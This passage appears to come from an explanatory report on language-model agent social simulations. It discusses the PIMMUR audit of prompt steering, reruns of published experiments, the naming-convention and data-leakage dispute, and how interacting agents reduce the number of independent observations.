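These additions gave Gemma facts it needed, but the sentence about checking the workspace contained no information about GPT-6 Astra's task or partner. The CFD also adds no facts about a game, but it changes which risks an agent takes. A low score under one prompt may therefore result from missing information, a missing habit or poorly chosen risks, and each would need a different fix.

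Each run of the store experiment used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show how models with these different habits would work together. If GPT-6 Astra shared a task with Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini might find Astra's result and submit the right answer, while Astra kept checking the store even though Gemini had added nothing to it.

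## How much of the reported social behaviour comes from the experimenters' prompts

In the shared-store experiment, deleting one sentence from the prompt almost stopped GPT-6 Astra's agents from reading one another's results. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* audits published simulations and examines, among other things, how many depend on their prompts in this way. The researchers searched four databases for simulations of social behaviour among language-model agents that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. Language models did most of the screening, which left 350 papers describing 576 simulations.

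### The six requirements

The name PIMMUR comes from the initials of six requirements, which the auditors drew up after a pilot review of 39 papers.

| Requirement | What it demands | A design that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | Agents have only a name and a number of friends |
| Interaction | Agents affect one another | The prompt states that ten others chose option A, but the ten don't exist |
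| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | Each agent rewords a message once and never acts again |
| Minimal-Control | The instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | A study of confirmation bias tells agents to show confirmation bias |
| Unawareness | A model can't work out what the experiment is about | The prompt lists who likes whom and asks whether the agent's own opinion will be positive or negative |
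| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about real people | Researchers compare the results only with a simplified mathematical theory |

Confirmation bias is the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views.

The auditors found that 91.1% of the simulations fail at least one requirement and 2.4% meet all six. For the remaining 6.5%, too little was presumably published to judge them on every requirement. The auditors left missing entries out of their calculations and regard their pass rates as upper bounds, since a simulation whose prompt is missing is more likely to have failed than passed.

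The 91.1% failure rate is less severe than it sounds, because a simulation fails if it misses any one of six requirements. If two thirds of simulations met each requirement and the failures were independent, about 91% would miss at least one. The results for individual requirements are more informative, and two of those requirements directly concern prompts.

To test Unawareness, the auditors showed six current models the instructions from each simulation and asked them to name the social phenomenon under study. The models named it correctly in 65.2% of cases on average. People who guess the purpose of a psychology experiment often behave as they think the experimenter wants, and the worry is that agents may do the same. To test Minimal-Control, six models read the instructions together with the simulation's goal and judged whether anything in them would steer agents towards that goal. They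 flagged 50.6% of the instructions on average.

### Which simulations the models recognise

Both figures vary widely with the kind of simulation. The table shows averages across the six models.

| Kind of simulation | Simulations | Recognised | Judged to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity and peer influence | 34 | 83.9% | 39.6% |
| Norms, institutions and culture | 27 | 62.5% | 49.2% |
| Collaboration and division of labour | 22 | 47.2% | 68.5% |
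| Open-ended agent societies | 10 | 25.0% | 56.2% |
| All kinds | 576 | 65.2% | 50.6% |

Open-ended societies, the group that includes Smallville and Moltbook, are hard to recognise because their agents can do so many things that no single phenomenon stands out. In the auditors' final verdicts, a simulation fails on Unawareness if at least three of the six models recognise it, and on Minimal-Control if at least three find steering. Seven of the eight open-ended societies (87.5%) pass on Unawareness, but only three (37.5%) pass on Minimal-Control, and none passes on Realism. With only eight simulations, a single changed verdict would move a pass rate by 12.5 points.

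Training data can still influence these societies when they meet the Unawareness criterion. A model that doesn't recognise that it is in an experiment about the spread of news can still have learned from its training data how people respond to a party invitation.

At the other extreme, only two of the 19 games about public goods and shared resources (10.5%) pass on Unawareness. GovSim's fishery belongs to this family of games.

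Simulations of collaboration are the most relevant to coordination. The models recognised fewer than half of them but judged more than two thirds of their instructions to be steering. Some of this is hard to avoid, because researchers who study whether a team can finish a job together have to tell the agents about the job, and a strict judge may count "work together to finish it" as a hint. But with a proportion this high, readers of such a study should probably look at the instructions first.

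### Five experiments without the hints

A flawed prompt can still produce a correct result. To see whether the flaws mattered, the auditors reran five published experiments, first with the original design and then with a stricter one.

| Experiment | What the original prompt supplied | What the auditors did instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | An instruction to show confirmation bias | Deleted it | Believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
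| Friends and enemies | All the relationships in the group | Let agents talk and infer them | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Message chain | An instruction to pass messages on "as accurately as possible" | Deleted it | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Herding | A list of other agents' answers | Let agents discuss the question | Agents adopted others' answers less often |
| Network growth | Each agent's number of friends | Let newcomers chat with everyone | The broad pattern survived |

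The fake-news experiment is the cleanest of the five because the auditors changed only one sentence of the prompt, which was about confirmation bias. Thirty GPT-3.5 Turbo agents talked to one another for 20 rounds, and two of them started with a false story. Without the sentence, agents often asked for independent verification before believing the story. When the story contradicted elementary science, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, all the agents disbelieved it within five rounds in nearly every run.

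About a third of the agents still believed the false news at the end, so the sentence explains much, but not all, of the original effect. When the auditors reworded the prompts to check whether the result depended on the particular wording, the gap shrank from 23.3 to 16.1 percentage points but remained statistically significant.

The experiment on friends and enemies tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of balance. A group of three is balanced if all three are friends or if two friends share an enemy, and a later version of the theory also treats three mutual enemies as balanced. In the original design, the prompt told an agent how it felt about each of the others and how one of them felt about the other, then asked whether its new opinion would be "negative or positive". Some agents cited Heider's theory while deciding. This is direct evidence that recognising an experiment can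 affect behaviour, which the recognition test alone can't provide.

In the stricter version, an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the awkwardness but stayed friends with both. However, the auditors had changed several things at once, giving the agents personalities, letting them converse, hiding the relationships, and having them describe their opinions in their own words. When the auditors introduced the changes step by step, conversation alone made almost no difference. Adding personalities brought the share of balanced groups 14 percentage points below the original. Hiding the experiment's purpose as well brought it 26 points below, so roughly half of the fall came before the auditors had hidden anything.

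The measure of opinions also changed. The original agents answered "positive" or "negative", whereas a simple program rated the tone of the new agents' descriptions. Language models tend to be polite, so a courteous description of an enemy could count as friendship. An earlier version of the audit reported that 10.9% of groups in the stricter design were balanced, rather than 34.4%, which also suggests that the size of the effect depends on details of the setup.

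In the message chains, fifteen agents passed on a text one after another, much as an invitation travels from Paul to Ruth to Clara. The auditors measured how close each version was in meaning to the original. The meaning drifted faster when they didn't ask the agents to be accurate. These chains did not differ significantly from chains in which the auditors told agents to be as inaccurate as possible. But the p-value of 0.079 was close to significance, so the result is poor evidence that there is no difference.

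To test herding, the auditors used 2,152 multiple-choice questions. The odds that an agent gave up its first answer for the one its peers favoured were 1.54 times as high when it read a list of their answers as when it talked to them. If 30% of agents switched after a discussion, about 40% would switch after reading a list. The list may have prompted agents to act out a well-known experiment, or agents in a conversation may have been less sure what the majority thought.

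The network experiment is the exception. Agents joined a group one at a time and chose up to three friends each. In the original, newcomers saw how many friends everyone had, which practically invites them to pick the popular ones. In the stricter version, each newcomer chatted with every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and chose from those. The auditors described both networks with a power law,

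P(k) ∝ k^(−α)

where P(k) is the share of agents with k friends. It describes a group in which most agents have few friends and a handful have very many. The exponent α was 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one, a difference well within the margin of error. A few agents became popular even though nobody could see a popularity score.

The stricter, more realistic version needs about 45,000 conversations per run with 300 agents. With the original study's 2,500 agents, it would have needed more than three million.

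### How reliable the audit is

The figure for steering depends heavily on which model does the judging. GPT-5.6 found steering in 72.0% of the instructions and Gemini 3.7 Flash in only 26.9%, so the average of 50.6% hides a wide disagreement. To check the models, the auditors compared their verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two judges agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the auditors selected papers for the review, the models and human reviewers agreed on 97% of a sample, compared with 67.3% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.91. On steering, the mean kappa was 0.49, and individual models ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.49 would mean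 that a model and a person disagreed about one simulation in four.

Many disagreements between the models and the auditors were about personality traits such as extroversion, which the models often flagged as steering but the auditors consider a legitimate way to create a varied population. In a study of coordination, those flags may be justified, because sociable traits like Eddy Lin's in Smallville can raise attendance at a party.

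The Smallville paper was one of only four in the pilot review to meet all six requirements, but it is a borderline case under the auditors' rule for the full review. That rule counts an instruction as steering if the simulation would run without it but the reported phenomenon would probably disappear. The instruction that gives Isabella the intention to hold a party counts as steering if the phenomenon is the party, but if the phenomenon is the spread of news, it only supplies the news to be spread.

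The recognition figure may be too high for the original agents, many of which ran on much older models than the 2026 ones the auditors tested. In the pilot review, which used models from 2024 and 2025, the rate was 50.8%, although the set of papers was also different. A model that can name an experiment when asked also won't necessarily think of it while playing a part.

The five reruns show what can go wrong, but not how often. The auditors chose papers with public code that claimed to reproduce human behaviour and violated either Minimal-Control or Unawareness. Results from a random sample might have held up better. The reruns whose models are named used old ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini). None of the five involved a joint activity such as a party or a shared task. A prompt sentence that changes what agents believe may have more or less effect on whether they turn up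 to a party on time.

The auditors apply their requirements only to claims about human society. They exempt studies that test only whether a group of machines does something, since those machines don't have to resemble people. For example, the four agents that killed the Ender Dragon in Minecraft coordinated whether or not a human team would have done it the same way. Realism hardly matters in such cases, but it still matters whether someone wrote the result into the prompt.

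### The dispute over naming conventions

Naming games limit the influence of training data because their outcome is arbitrary, but researchers disagree about how much. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked one of ten letters as a name for something. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included the results of its last five meetings but never mentioned a larger group, and no reward depended on group-wide agreement.

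With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Chance only partly determined which letter won. In one test with only the letters M and Q, agents had no significant preference in their first meeting. In the second, they nearly always repeated a letter that had matched (99.4%) and dropped one that hadn't (97.3%). In the third, they favoured M. After one particular pair of mismatches, they chose M 84.8% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two percentages would be equal if agents treated the letters alike.

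Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because agents without a history don't show it. But a single agent would presumably show the same preference if an experimenter typed that history into its prompt. The preference would then be a property of the model, and the meetings between agents would produce the histories that trigger it.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the program narrows an agent's list of candidate names to the last one that matched, which makes further matches more likely. They also object that the models had learned the game before the experiment. They showed the experiment's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination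 game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge.

Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an outsider can't tell whether agents are forming a convention or acting out descriptions of conventions from their training data, because both would produce the same record. Replacing the letters with unusual symbols probably wouldn't help, because models could still recognise the game from its structure. They suggest inventing a game that couldn't be in any model's training data, but it would also have to capture something interesting about people. They add that experiments on humans have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to play certain games as the theory predicts.

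In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, defend the narrowing rule as a standard part of such experiments and point out that quick agreement within pairs can obstruct agreement across a group. If Ruth and Paul settle on M while Clara and a neighbour settle on Q, Ruth and Clara will clash when they meet. When the researchers asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, every answer was one player. GPT-4.1 had told Barrie and Törnberg that rational players would "lock in" to their first success, but agents that did so would never agree as a group.

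Simple arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose there are two letters and every agent follows the rule seen in the second meeting, keeping its letter after a match and switching after a mismatch. When an M-user meets a Q-user, both switch, which still leaves one user of each letter. When two users of the same letter meet, neither switches. The number of M-users therefore never changes, so a divided group stays divided. Agreement has to come from something beyond this rule, most likely from how agents weigh several remembered meetings at once.

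Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that groups sometimes abandoned a letter they had agreed on, which agents following a memorised script should not have done. When the researchers added enough agents that always used the other letter, the whole group switched to it. Some groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned an agreed letter even without that pressure.

These results are good evidence against a fixed script but weaker evidence against a learned habit. A model that learned in training to copy what its partners recently did could produce both the agreement and the reversal. The habit would come from the training data and the incentive to use it from the prompt, while the meetings would still help determine which letter won. That is enough to support the narrow claim that a convention can form without a central authority, but it doesn't show that the agents would coordinate in a situation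 unlike anything in their training.

The researchers concede that contamination is a serious problem for other experiments. In informal trials in 2024, most models' outputs attributed their choices in the ultimatum game, a test of fairness, to the published literature. The researchers also admit that it is hard to test conclusively whether a model that recognises a game uses that information when it plays. The PIMMUR auditors suggest running simulations on models trained only on historical texts. If those texts ended in 1950, a model couldn't have learned about later experiments from them, but it would still have learned how people behave at parties.

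### Why a whole town is one observation

Even with every hint removed from the prompt, a simulated town of 25 agents does not provide 25 independent observations, because agents that talk to one another influence one another. Statistical tests usually assume that observations are independent.

Suppose Paul invites 25 neighbours to supper, and attendance depends on whether Clara mentions it at the market on Monday. She does in half of all runs, and 20 neighbours come; in the other half nobody comes, so average attendance is 40%. A researcher who sees one successful run and treats the neighbours as independent would estimate attendance at 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 96%, which excludes the true average.

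Statisticians measure this problem with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs and 1 if they are identical. With n agents in total and m agents per run, the effective number of observations is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In Paul's case ρ is two thirds, so his 25 neighbours are worth about one and a half independent observations.

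Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, looked for such effects among copies of a single model. In each run, eight copies received one of two short briefings about how to spend a budget. In some runs they then discussed it for 30 rounds, and in others they had no contact. All the copies filled in a ten-question personality test at the beginning and the end. The researchers added up the absolute changes in five traits:

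d = Σ |after − before|

On the main model, conversation increased this drift by 0.917 points with one budget and 0.912 with another. That is only about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale, but the questions were unrelated to budgets.

Private reflection could also have caused much of the increase. In a control condition, each agent wrote the same number of private reflections without a partner, and this reproduced about three quarters of the increase. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect also depended on the model. GPT-4.1-mini drifted only 0.112 points more with one budget and 0.003 with the other.

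Drift doesn't imply dependence, because every agent could change in its own way. The highest ρ that Zheng and colleagues calculated was 0.129, from five runs of eight agents. That makes the divisor 1 + 7 × 0.129, or about 1.9, so the 40 agents count as only 21 independent ones. Oddly, this value came from runs in which the agents never spoke to one another. In the runs with conversation, ρ was 0.034 for one budget, so the 64 agents counted as about 52, and slightly negative for the other, so the 64 agents counted as about 64.

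The measured dependence was therefore small, at least on a personality test, though estimates from so few runs are rough. The design is a better reason for caution, because agents with a shared history can push one another in the same direction, and researchers can't tell from a single run how strongly they did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that "each interacting population is therefore one replicate", however many agents it contains. They recommend calculating uncertainty from whole runs and comparing those runs with matching ones in which the agents don't interact.

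By that standard, many results rest on very few observations. With three runs that include a change and three that don't, the six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the usual two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.10. This limit applies to Choi and colleagues' reruns of Smallville. The gap in attendance there is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but a smaller effect would have needed more runs. The published comparison between the Claude and Grok towns in Emergence World has only one observation for each town.
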